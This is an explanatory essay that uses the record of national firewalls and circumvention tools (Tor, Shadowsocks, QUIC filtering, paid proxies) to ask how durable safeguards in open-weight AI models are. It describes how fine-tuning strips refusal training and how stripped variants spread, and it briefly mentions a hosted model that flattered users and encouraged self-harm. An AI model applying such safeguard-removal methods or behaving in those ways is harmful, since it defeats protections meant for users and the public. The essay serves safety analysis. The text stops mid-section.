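# What the history of network filtering says about the durability of safeguards in open AI weights

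## What are network filters, deployment controls and controls in the weights, and what does "durable" mean?

A network filter sits on the route between a user and an online service and blocks or slows chosen traffic. Governments, schools, employers and internet providers have run such filters for about three decades, and the best known is the Great Firewall of China. People have been getting round them for just as long, which is usually called circumvention. They often use a virtual private network (VPN), which passes a user's traffic through another computer that the filter does not block.

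AI developers have a similar problem, because their models can produce material the developers do not want to supply, such as help with a crime. A developer can train limits into the model, or put filters, monitoring and account checks around a service it hosts. Some developers also let anyone download their models, and only the trained limits come with the download. Researchers have spent only a few years studying how long those limits last once other people have the model. The history of firewalls and their evasion provides a much longer record of what happens to a control when people try to defeat it.

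### One request and four places to stop it

When someone types a question to a chatbot on a laptop, the browser first looks up the website's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. It then opens a connection across several networks and sends the question. The company's servers check the user's account, run the model on the question and send back the answer. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), an Internet Architecture Board document, traces an ordinary web request in this way and lists eight points where somebody could stop it. Four places matter for a chatbot.

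An endpoint filter, such as parental-control software, acts on the laptop itself, before the question leaves it. In 2015, South Korea required telecommunications companies to install a blocking app on phones sold to people under 19 (Zhang and Sastry, 2025, *Censorship Chokepoints*). Software on the device has access to everything the user's programs send and receive, so it can block narrowly, with little harm to other uses. But it needs the user's cooperation, because an unwilling user can disable it or use another device.

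A network filter acts on the route between a user and a service. Its operator can return a false DNS answer, drop the connection or slow it down. Master and Spafford report in *A Survey and Taxonomy of Internet Censorship Methods* that some censors prefer methods that look like a bad connection, so that users blame their internet provider. When a user asks a chatbot a question, encryption hides the question from the filter's operator, who can then see little more than addresses, packet sizes and timing. Blocking a whole chatbot is therefore much easier than blocking one question to it.

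A deployment-layer control runs on the company's servers, where the text is readable again. The company can refuse the account, run a classifier (a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) on both the question and the answer, and watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Barnes and colleagues advise that the best way to block a service is to disable it at the server, which the operator of a hosted model already controls.

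A weight-level control acts within the calculation that produces the model's answer, so there is no separate program to bypass. The user gets a refusal or an answer that shows no knowledge of the subject.

These controls also differ in how easily people can adjust them. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) models a censor as a classifier that picks out suspect traffic, a cost function that counts the collateral damage of blocking it, and a decision based on both. Collateral damage is the legitimate use that a control also blocks, and the resulting harm to whoever runs the control. A company that screens questions to its chatbot has to make the same trade-off, and it can loosen the screen the same day if it blocks too many harmless questions. With a weight-level control, the developer makes the trade-off during training, and every published copy keeps its release setting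 unless its holder changes it.

### What remains on the user's own hardware

Now suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a home computer. The question no longer crosses a network, and no company receives it.

| Control | Who runs it for a hosted model | What remains when the user runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint filter | Whoever administers the device | Possible, but the owner of the device can remove it |
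| Network filter | Internet provider, employer or government | Can hinder the download, but has no hold on later use |
| Deployment-layer control | The company that hosts the model | Nothing, unless the user chooses to install a filter |
| Weight-level control | The developer, through training | The whole control, until somebody changes the weights |

Developers can publish an input or output filter alongside the weights, and businesses that build products on the model may find it useful. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that disabling the filter is trivial for a user who does not want it. Account checks fail because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, rules about access cannot apply to weights that are by definition broadly accessible.

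The developer also loses the ability to withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, is downloaded over 3 million times a month. Websites that host models can delete their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks and safeguards, describes this as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere.

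### Weights, fine-tuning, and refusing versus not knowing

A language model is a large network of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each calculation affects the next. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

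Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of medical images. It changes the same weights as the original training, by the same basic method. A developer can fine-tune a model to add a safeguard, and anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune it again to remove the safeguard, without paying for the expensive original training. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards.

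Refusal training makes a model decline certain requests. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals, or they have people rate its answers and then reward the kind those people preferred. Because training produced the refusals, later training may also disturb them, as *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) observes.

Refusing to do something is different from not knowing how. A locksmith who declines to open a stranger's door still knows how to open it and might agree for enough money, but someone who never learned the trade would have to learn it first, however much they were offered.

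Much of the evidence suggests that refusal training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little more fine-tuning can bring the hidden capability back. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews later work on the activity inside models. It reports that training after the first stage changed the internal pattern associated with refusal but kept the representations of knowledge, and that models can encode "this is harmful" separately from "refuse this". If so, a person could weaken the refusal without removing the knowledge or the recognition of harm.

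The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that evidence from selected models and settings fits this account, but says the evidence does not establish that later training affects only style or that safety as a whole is just a filter added to the end of the model. Refusal may be easy to separate in one family of models and harder to separate in another.

In data filtering, the developer leaves chosen material out of training so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues expected that drawing harmful behaviour out of such a model would be much harder, since an attacker would have to teach it the subject. However, their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool.

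### Five parts of durability

Researchers who work on open-weight models already use the term "durable safeguards". *A Few Steps Further* (2026) uses it for work on whether a safety measure remains effective after other people fine-tune a released model. That is a good test of a single copy, but it leaves out most of what determines whether a network filter works. A school filter that one determined student gets around can still work against everyone else. A broader definition of durability is how long, against whom and at what cost a control keeps its effect once people try to defeat it. This definition has five parts that researchers can measure, at least in principle.

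The difficulty of the first bypass is the time, money and skill that the first person to succeed needs, and the risk they take. For a network filter, this means finding a way through. For weights, researchers may measure it in training steps, amount of text, computing power or human effort, and Casper and colleagues list this variety among the reasons evaluations are hard to compare. They also estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a large step count can make a bypass look harder than it is.

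Bypassing a control can take far less effort for later users, because the first person to do it can share the result. People who use a VPN app don't need to understand the filter. Similarly, people who use a stripped variant, a redistributed copy of an open model without its refusals, don't need to do any fine-tuning.

Another measure of durability is the share of users who bypass the control at all. A control can add friction, meaning time, money, skill or risk, without making access impossible, and many people give up or never try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users of open-weight models to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but remains concerned about highly motivated malicious users. How much a small share matters depends on what the control is for. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) criticises designers of circumvention tools for assuming that censors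 want all or nothing, when a censor may accept partial blocking. Partial blocking is not enough for a developer worried about a single person with a weapon.

Most controls fail at some point, so it matters how long the defender takes to repair them. Barnes and colleagues write that a block is unlikely to last if the operator sets it up and then leaves it alone, and that blocklists need continual upkeep. Research they cite on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, noted that the effects of legal action against file sharing often fade after about six months. The host of a closed model can send a repair to all its users at once, whereas the publisher of an open model can release a better version but cannot make anybody adopt it.

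The last part is loss of usefulness, which can affect whoever imposes the control or whoever removes it. Network filter operators who cannot read encrypted traffic may be tempted to block all of it, which would also stop online banking and shopping. Master and Spafford describe countries that choose more targeted methods to limit such economic damage. Outsiders rarely know how much the damage matters to a censor, so *Censorship Resistance* proposes the number of people inconvenienced as a rough substitute. With weights, the person who removes the control may also lose usefulness, if the altered model becomes worse at everything else. A safeguard that nobody could remove without ruining the model would be durable in practice, even if removing it took only an hour.

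These measurements can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A school with 1,000 pupils blocks a games website. One pupil spends 20 hours finding a way round the block and sends the link to friends, who each need a minute to use it. By Friday 300 pupils are playing. The first bypass took a teenager a lot of work, so the filter did well by that measure. Spread over 300 pupils, however, those 20 hours come to four minutes each, and 30 per cent of the school has got through. On Monday the administrator blocks the link, and the pupils need a new way round. An administrator who could not change the filter after installing it, like the publisher of an open-weight model, would have to leave the one-minute route open to every later pupil.

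### Two opposing expectations

It seems reasonable to expect that a control in a model's weights should be harder to escape than a filter around the model. Someone who gets past a network filter reaches the service undamaged, because the filter is separate from it. Removing a control from the weights means altering the model itself, which may damage it. And if the developer kept the dangerous material out of training, the model has no knowledge of it to recover. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method meant to make safeguards survive tampering, and concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable".

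It seems just as reasonable to expect that a limit cannot last once it is in the hands of someone who wants to remove it. Endpoint filters support this view, since the person who controls the device can switch them off. Someone with a copy of the weights can make as many attempts as they like, in private, and the developer cannot respond. According to *A Few Steps Further*, the attacker alone controls the budget for fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them sufficiently onerous.

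The two expectations lead to different predictions. If being inside the model determines how durable a safeguard is, the first bypass should take more effort for weights than for network filters, and models stripped of their safeguards should be noticeably worse. If users' possession of the model determines it, removal should be easy or become easy, and once one person has removed the safeguards, the result should spread to others with no repair to stop it. Barnes and colleagues concluded that network filters also become less effective over time, as easier tools for getting round them appear, so they are not a fixed standard for comparison.

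## How has the contest between national firewalls and circumvention tools gone?

Much of what outsiders know about how well filters withstand years of attempts to evade them comes from China. Researchers have tested the Great Firewall since at least 2006, often by renting a server inside the country, sending traffic from it to their own computer abroad, and comparing what left with what arrived. Over the nearly two decades their measurements cover, the firewall's operators and the developers of circumvention tools repeatedly changed their methods in response to each other.

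### Addresses, domain names and keywords

The early firewall used lists to decide what to block. Routers dropped traffic to listed numerical addresses, and the firewall gave false DNS answers for listed sites. Equipment on the route also searched unencrypted web traffic for listed words. When it found one, it sent forged "reset" messages, which tell a computer that the other end has closed the connection.

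These methods had side effects and gaps. Many websites can share one address, so blocking it can also cut off unrelated sites, as *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* notes. *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers sent DNS queries to several million Chinese addresses and found that the forged replies also disrupted communication outside China. Clayton, Murdoch and Watson showed in 2006 that keyword filtering had a more basic weakness, because two computers could keep exchanging data if both ignored the forged resets.

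Encryption then hid much of the text that the firewall had been searching. *How China Is Blocking Tor* (Winter and Lindskog, 2012) reports a test of the website of the Tor Project, which gives away circumvention software. The firewall cut the connection as soon as it detected the site's name in an unencrypted request, but the encrypted version of the site loaded normally.

### Tor's unlisted relays and the firewall's probes

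Tor is a network of volunteer-run computers, called relays, that pass a user's traffic along a chain to hide who is visiting what. Its designers mainly wanted anonymity, but people in censored countries found that it also worked as a proxy with many entrances. But Tor published the list of those entrances, so a censor could download it. In February 2012 Winter and Lindskog tried to connect from a server in China to all 2,819 public relays. They reached 47 of them, or 1.6 per cent, and three days later only one of those 47 still answered.

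By then the Tor Project had set aside some relays as "bridges", which it left off the public list. It let anyone get a few of their addresses at a time, by email or through a website, so that nobody could easily collect them all. This worked against a censor who relied on lists. But in October 2011 a user in China reported that new bridges stopped working within minutes, even though nobody had published their addresses.

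China's firewall was finding Tor bridges by active probing. When a Tor program opened a connection, it sent a list of the encryption methods it supported, and no other program sent that exact list. When the firewall detected this list, other computers in China contacted the suspected bridge and tried to start a Tor connection. If the bridge responded as a Tor relay would, the firewall blocked it. Winter and Lindskog imitated Tor connections to their own bridge for 17 days and attracted 3,295 probes. About half came from one address, but nearly all the rest came from addresses that appeared only once, so a bridge's owner could not just make a list of addresses to ignore.

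Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues (2015), in *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers*, explain why a censor would probe suspected circumvention servers. Newer tools used the same encryption as ordinary secure websites, so blocking all traffic encrypted this way would have disrupted a great deal of legitimate use. With probing, the firewall could flag suspects using a quick but unreliable test, then check each one before blocking it.

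To confirm that users' connections triggered the firewall's probes, Ensafi and colleagues set up six private bridges abroad and had a computer in China connect to each one. They also set up nine control bridges that nobody in China contacted, to separate the probes from the random scanning that every server on the internet receives. In five years of server logs kept by one of the researchers, the first probes appeared in January 2013.

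Tor's developers responded with a series of disguises for its traffic. The first, obfs2, came out in 2012 and scrambled the whole connection to look like random data, but it sent the key at the start, where a censor could read it. Its successor, obfs3, fixed this by having the two ends agree on a key in secret, and by the summer of 2015 it had about 8,000 simultaneous users. A censor could still identify an obfs3 server by connecting to it. Later designs, including obfs4, required the user's first message to prove knowledge of a secret that was handed out with the server's address. A censor that had only seen the address in passing traffic could no longer confirm that the server was running Tor by connecting to it.

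### Domain fronting

Other developers tried to make blocking too disruptive for censors to accept. Large cloud companies and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, serve many customers from the same addresses. In domain fronting, which Tor implemented as meek, the visible part of a connection names a harmless site on such a network, while the encrypted part names the proxy the user wants to reach. The censor sees a visit to a major company and can stop it only by cutting off that company's other customers too.

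The firewall's operators noticed this method, and Ensafi and colleagues found probes that checked whether a server could be used in this way to reach Google's App Engine, a hosting service. Makers of filtering equipment also learned to recognise meek by small peculiarities in how it opened an encrypted connection, so censors could block it without blocking the whole company.

The method also depended on companies that had never promised to support it. The threat of collateral damage protected users only while those companies were willing to risk that damage to their own services. Google and Amazon both stopped allowing the method in 2018. *Advancing Obfuscation Strategies to Counter China's Great Firewall* (Li, 2025), a general overview, adds that Chinese pressure on content networks has made it harder to sustain.

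### Shadowsocks and traffic with no recognisable features

Shadowsocks is a simple proxy program that became especially popular in China. In a 2015 survey of 371 students and staff at Tsinghua University in Beijing, 21 per cent used it. One half of the program runs on the user's device and the other on a rented server abroad, and all traffic between them is encrypted from the first byte. Its developers hoped that a censor would find nothing to recognise in this traffic, which does not imitate a web page or anything else.

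From May 2019, users reported widespread blocking of Shadowsocks, a circumvention tool. For *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks* (2020), Alice, Bob and colleagues ran their own Shadowsocks servers for four months and sent web traffic through them from China. The firewall picked out likely Shadowsocks connections by the size and randomness of the first packet, then sent probes to the server to check. Some probes replayed a genuine user's earlier message to see how the server would react. The researchers collected 51,837 probes from 12,300 addresses, but clock readings in the packets showed that a small number of central systems controlled them all.

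Most reports of large-scale blocking of Shadowsocks came at politically sensitive times, such as the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square protests. The evidence for the earliest episodes is mixed, because another team tested Shadowsocks daily during two political congresses in 2017 and 2018 and saw no blocking. Meanwhile, the program's developers changed how its servers responded to unknown clients, so that probes revealed less. The updated versions worked in China from September 2020.

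Fully encrypted circumvention tools stopped working in China on 6 November 2021, two days before a major Communist Party meeting. This time the firewall was blocking servers without probing them first. Wu, Sippe and colleagues spent six months sending specially made packets from China to servers in the United States to find out how the blocking worked (*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, 2023).

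Researchers found that the firewall detected Shadowsocks traffic by ruling out ordinary traffic. Most ordinary connections begin with readable text or the standard opening of a common protocol, and their data usually contains noticeably more zeros than ones. Encrypted data looks random, with about as many zeros as ones. The firewall let a connection through if its first packet had any of the ordinary features, and could block it if it had none. Shadowsocks traffic was detectable because its developers had removed every recognisable feature from it.

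### How many mistakes a censor will accept

Wu and colleagues also measured how widely the firewall applied these rules. They sent random data from Beijing to a sample of addresses across the internet and got clear results for 5.5 million. The firewall did not block connections to 98 per cent of these. The rest mostly belonged to data centres that rent servers to individuals, where people tend to put proxies. Even there, the firewall blocked a given connection only 26.3 per cent of the time.

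A single detection was enough to block further connections to the same server for up to three minutes. The researchers found that each connection carried the same independent risk of detection, so a user who opened ten would have only about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding detection on all of them.

To estimate the error rate, the team applied the rules to a copy of the traffic at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules would have blocked about 0.6 per cent of 1.7 billion connections over three months. The researchers expected almost no circumvention traffic on an American campus, so they counted nearly all of these blocks as errors. The rate in China could differ because people there use different services.

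An error rate of 0.6 per cent can still be too high when proxies are rare. If one connection in every 1,000 goes to a proxy, a million connections would include 1,000 to proxies, and the filter would wrongly flag about 6,000 others. Even if it caught every proxy, six out of seven of its blocks would be mistakes. This would explain why the firewall inspected only connections to certain data centres and acted on about a quarter of them. Both limits let more proxies through, but they protected far more ordinary traffic. Wu and colleagues suggest that inspecting fewer connections also saved computing power.

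The researchers sent developers a fix on 13 January 2022. It made the start of a connection look slightly less random and required no changes to the servers. Three developers had added it to their programs by the next day. Wu and colleagues called it a stopgap that the censor could defeat fairly easily, but it was still working in February 2023. The firewall's operators ended this blocking on 15 March 2023, according to a timeline in Wu's later talk, also titled *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*. By then the firewall had a newer system, started in October 2022, that targeted proxies using ordinary web encryption.

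### Reading the site's name in QUIC traffic

QUIC is a newer way of carrying web traffic. The internet company Cloudflare estimated that it accounted for over 30 per cent of web requests in 2024. QUIC encrypts even the first packet, which contains the name of the site the user wants. The two ends have not yet agreed on a secret at that point, so QUIC makes the key for this packet from information that travels with it. Anyone watching the connection can work out the key, but must use computing power to do this for every new connection.

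*Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 7 April 2024 the Great Firewall began checking QUIC packets for the names of forbidden sites across a whole country's traffic. If a packet named one, the firewall dropped everything the user sent to that server for the next three minutes. Over three months the researchers tested almost seven million site names and found 58,207 that the firewall blocked at some point. About a third of those sites did not offer QUIC.

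In a week of tests from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, the firewall blocked the largest share of forbidden connections in the early morning and the smallest during the day, when more people were online. The researchers suspected that decrypting QUIC traffic was overloading the equipment. To test this, they sent extra QUIC traffic through the firewall in the quiet hours, and it missed more forbidden connections as the load rose. The same amount of random data had no such effect.

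The operators had reduced the firewall's work where they could, for example by having it skip packets that looked like replies from a server. On traffic from an American university, this shortcut would have left only 30 per cent of the relevant packets to consider, while still covering 92 per cent of the opening packets that mattered. But this and the other shortcuts the researchers found also gave developers gaps to exploit.

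The system also exposed computers in China to a new kind of attack. The firewall acted on a single packet without checking who had sent it, so an outsider could forge one and make China's own filter cut off a Chinese computer from a foreign server. Zohaib and colleagues tested this on their own machines, using one server in China and others in 32 cloud regions abroad, and seriously disrupted 17 of the 32 connections. Used against foreign DNS servers, the attack could have caused widespread outages in China. The team reported the problem to China's national computer emergency centre in early 2025 and got no reply. In March the firewall stopped reacting to QUIC traffic coming into the country, which blocked part of the attack, according to a poster by the team.

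Some of the circumvention was accidental. In September 2024 Google's Chrome browser began sending opening messages too large for a single packet, partly because it was adopting encryption keys meant to resist future quantum computers. The firewall did not reassemble the split messages, so it could not always find the site's name. Firefox made a similar change in April 2025. A software library that many circumvention tools use added the feature that May, and within about two weeks four of the tools had it. A censor who blocked all such traffic would now also block two of the world's main browsers.

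### Proxies as a subscription business

Many people in China now pay for circumvention much as they pay for mobile data. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies underground businesses that sell access to a set of proxy servers. Customers call these businesses "airports", probably because the Shadowsocks logo is a paper plane. The researchers found 3,431 active sales sites, which they consider a minimum, but one business may run several. People in the trade estimate that there are several hundred operators.

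Of 1,667 people who answered a survey about how they get round the firewall, 55 per cent used an "airport", a paid proxy service. The researchers recruited them through online circumvention communities, so they were probably more skilled and motivated than most users. People who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. The median monthly plan on sale offered 500 gigabytes for $4.27.

The service can be faster than an ordinary connection. The team subscribed to 35 airports and downloaded a test file every hour for a week. The median speed was 131.6 megabits per second, about twice that of a direct connection to the same uncensored file. At the slowest hour, the airports delivered about 72 megabits per second, against 7 for the direct connection. A customer usually connects to a server inside China, which passes the traffic to another server abroad. Operators say they lease private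 international lines between the two servers, which would avoid both the firewall and its congestion. The researchers could not observe these lines.

Individual airports are much less dependable than these averages suggest. The connection was almost unusable in 15 per cent of the speed tests, and most of these failures came from four airports. The team had subscribed to its airports by the spring of 2025, and only 15 still worked for its last tests in late August. Authorities regularly take airports down, and operators sometimes disappear with their customers' money. Several respondents said they paid for more than one service in case the first failed. Customers also usually pay through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which can identify them.

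The market survives because new operators can easily replace the old ones. About 95 per cent of the sales sites run on one of two free software packages, so setting up an airport takes little technical skill. But a flaw in either package can expose the customers of hundreds of businesses. Of eight well-known circumvention apps tested from Beijing for comparison, five, including NordVPN and ExpressVPN, did not work at all.

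An airport can get users past the national filter and still block some sites itself. When Habib and colleagues tried 368 sensitive websites through the 15 airports, 198 were blocked by at least one airport. Twelve of the airports blocked sites connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and nine blocked news outlets. Some operators may do this out of conviction and others to attract less attention from the police. Many customers may not mind, because they mainly want services such as Netflix and ChatGPT.

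### Blocking whole protocols or the whole network

A censor that accepts more collateral damage doesn't need to identify proxies so carefully. Zohaib and colleagues report that in March 2022 Russia blocked nearly all connections that used the standard version of QUIC, whichever site they were going to. The censor therefore didn't have to decrypt anything. Users lost some speed, but the damage was limited because browsers normally reach a site by an older method first and can continue with it if QUIC fails.

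Iran reportedly blocks and slows fully encrypted proxies. The fix that developers had made for China also worked there. One provider told Wu and colleagues that Iran had blocked its service completely until the provider adopted the fix in November 2022. By February 2023, the service had 850,000 daily users in the country.

An allow-list goes further by blocking everything except what the censor has approved. China's 2021 rules were a limited version of this, because they allowed familiar-looking traffic and put the rest at risk of being blocked. A proxy could get past them by making its traffic look familiar. If the list contained approved destinations instead, disguising the traffic would not help, and the proxy would have to run on an approved server. The censor would also have to find and approve every foreign service that the country's businesses, banks and universities needed, or the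 country would have to do without it.

A shutdown blocks even approved traffic. Proxies need a working connection, so none of the disguises described above help during a shutdown. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* says that censors often find blocking all or most traffic unattractive, although governments did it during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. A 2023 comparison of 70 countries by Master and Garman found that several still used total shutdowns. Shutdowns are technically simple and very hard to get round, but the country loses all other use of the internet while they last.

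### Cheap methods and quick repairs

Censors often used simpler methods than the ones researchers prepared for. In 2016 Tschantz and colleagues compared how researchers evaluated circumvention tools with what real censors were known to do. According to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement*, they found that censors concentrated on how users find a proxy and set up the connection, while researchers mostly worked on disguising the connection once it was running. Censors preferred passive methods that used few resources to complex ones. They also tried to avoid blocking legitimate traffic, whereas researchers studied attacks that would have blocked a lot of it.

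Most of the Chinese record fits this description. The firewall's operators blocked Tor using its public list of relays and its distinctive handshake, and later blocked Shadowsocks by checking only the first packet of each connection. The QUIC filter is a partial exception because decrypting so many packets takes a lot of computation. Its poor results at busy hours suggest why censors usually avoid such methods. The airports also succeeded with ordinary methods. Their operators used existing software, rented servers and, apparently, private lines, and did not need a new way to disguise traffic.

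Both sides could also tell when their methods had stopped working. The firewall's operators could study the country's live traffic, and they kept adjusting their rules. Wu and colleagues examined 282 recorded packets that had set off probes in an earlier study and found that the newer rules would have let 45 of them through. Developers usually got their first warning from users. When new blocking began in November 2021, people in China reported blocked servers the same day. Two days later a developer of Outline, a tool based on Shadowsocks, noticed a sudden drop in traffic from the country. Researchers published the first details of the blocking eight days after that.

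The developers often responded faster. Zohaib and colleagues suggest that resource limits and other priorities can delay repairs to the firewall, while a small software project can release a new version without going through a bureaucracy. Airport operators can replace a blocked foreign server without customers having to change anything.

Circumvention depended on somebody continuing to maintain the tools. One respondent to the airport survey described trying to help friends get online after Igniter, the proxy app they used on their Android phones, stopped working. Its developers had abandoned it, and there was no new version to install.

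## Why do filters still work on most people?

A paid proxy service in China costs a few dollars a month, yet most of the country's internet users do not seem to have one. Roberts's 2017 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* cites surveys in which only 3 to 5 per cent of urban residents reported using a VPN. Batke and Edelson, in *Evading the Locknet*, an account of Chinese internet censorship, found estimates of about 30 per cent of internet users for 2015 and 2018 and about 3 per cent for 2022, after the government began a crackdown on VPNs in 2017. They warn that many such estimates come from small samples or online surveys, or have no published method. Even the highest of these estimates would mean that about 70 per cent of users did not use a VPN.

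### Censorship as a tax

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist, divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening or punishing people for what they say. Flooding means publishing so much distracting material that people overlook the rest. She and her colleagues estimate that government workers write roughly 448 million such social media posts a year. Friction means adding to the cost and effort of getting information, and her main example is the Great Firewall.

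Roberts compares this burden to a tax. When a tax raises the price of something, people who care little about it buy something else, and only those with a strong reason and enough money keep buying. Survey answers from China fit this account. When researchers asked people who knew about circumvention why they didn't use it, many said they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much trouble. Very few said they were afraid. The people who got round the firewall were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than the rest.

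Many people do not know that a filter is making some sites harder for them to reach. In one survey of Chinese cities, only half of internet users knew that the firewall existed. Those who do know often have a Chinese alternative that works well enough. Batke and Edelson quote a user who set up a family chat on Signal, a foreign messaging app, but could not get their parents to switch because everyone else they knew was on WeChat. The user's mother disapproved of censorship but had no motivation to get round it.

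A summary of Roberts's later book, *Censored*, attributes to her the stronger claim that an incomplete filter serves the Chinese government better than a perfect one would. Businesses and well-connected people can get what they need from abroad, so they have less reason to complain, and most other people never look. This is hard to test from outside, because a government that wanted to close the gaps but couldn't would run a similar filter. The firewall's trouble with QUIC traffic at busy hours suggests that at least some of the gaps are unintended.

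### Free circumvention for Beijing students

Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether cost alone keeps people behind the firewall, in which case they should start reading blocked news once the cost is removed. Their study, *The Impact of Media Censorship*, included about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2019.

The researchers set aside 331 students who already used circumvention tools and randomly divided the rest into four groups. One group of 313 got a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Another 650 got the same subscription and four months of encouragement to read foreign news. A third group got only the encouragement, to test whether the messages alone changed anyone's views, and the fourth got neither.

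Of the students who got only the tool, 55 per cent activated it, despite repeated reminders. The researchers also gave some students a free account with Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86 per cent of them activated it within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the circumvention tool then made little use of it. Fewer than 5 per cent of the active users regularly visited foreign news sites, which works out to at most about six of the 313 students.

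The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly for things other than news, and Google's services took up the largest share. Encryption hid what they read on Google, Facebook and Twitter, so some may have seen political material there. However, their total time on foreign sites did not rise when there was more politically sensitive news.

Encouragement made a large difference only when it involved money. For two months the researchers sent newsletters that described blocked news sites and explained how their coverage differed from that of the Chinese press. Students hardly responded. For the next two months they ran quizzes with answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, and paid $2.50 for a correct answer in each of four rounds. Students who had activated the tool now spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

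The encouraged students kept reading after the payments stopped. For the remaining year or so of the experiment, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than the group with only the tool, even counting students who never activated the tool. By comparison, paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes a week. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about the hidden wealth of politicians and others, the encouraged students' reading time was more than double its average. When the free subscriptions ended, about 23 per cent of these students paid to continue.

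Their opinions changed as well. By the final survey they reported about 21 per cent less trust in the central government than students who had not been exposed to foreign news, and they expected economic growth of 5.9 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent in the unexposed group. The students who got encouragement without the tool answered much like those who got neither, so the newsletters and quizzes alone probably did not cause these changes.

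Chen and Yang conclude that the students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. They do not think fear explains the low demand, since a few dollars would hardly persuade a frightened student to visit a banned site. Habit may explain some of the continued reading, and the experiment could not fully separate habit from learning.

The researchers then used their results to simulate giving every student the tool. The share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers rose by only 3 percentage points. Adding encouragement for every student raised it by another 30 points, to 98 per cent. About half of the increase came from students telling their roommates. The simulation assumed the government would not respond, although the researchers thought giving the whole population access would probably lead to a crackdown.

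Chen and Yang argue that the firewall matters even though most students did not read foreign news when they could. Without it, foreign newspapers could advertise to Chinese readers and win them over, much as the quizzes did. The filter therefore affects what people want to read as well as what they can reach. The sample limits how far this applies to everyone else in China, since most of the students came from one elite university and about a quarter had dropped out by the final survey. The random groups also left out people who had already decided circumvention was worth paying for.

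### The sudden block of Instagram

A filter can also give people a reason to learn circumvention. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which millions of people in mainland China probably used. To study what these users did next, Roberts and William Hobbs collected public posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone who posted from there had to be using a circumvention tool.

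The number of people in the sample posting each day fell by nearly half, from an average of 6,368 to 3,376. The block worked by the usual standard, but the 53 per cent who remained were a far larger share than the few per cent of Chinese internet users who normally got round the firewall. Many of them seem to have learned how to get round it that week. VPN Express, a circumvention app, rose in a day from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

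The government blocked Instagram to keep out pictures of a protest, but a VPN that reaches Instagram also reaches everything else the firewall blocks. On the day of the block, Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600 per cent. At first the new users showed little interest in politics and mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but within days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as existing users. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also got more visits, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

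The exact numbers are uncertain because few people tag their posts with a location. Some of those who kept posting must already have had a VPN. Still, app downloads, new Twitter accounts and Wikipedia visits all rose at the same time, and Twitter use did not jump similarly in Hong Kong, where nothing was blocked.

Hobbs and Roberts expect this effect when a block is sudden, when people have no good substitute for what they lost, and when they face little risk of punishment. The Chinese government made Google slow and unreliable for years before blocking it completely in 2014, so users had time to move to other services. Crises can also make people look harder for information. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect during the pandemic.

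### Blocking one piracy site or fifty-three

British courts have ordered internet providers to block websites that offer pirated films and television. These blocks are easier to get round than the Great Firewall, because a user can visit another piracy site. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds of blocking. In May 2012 the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later.

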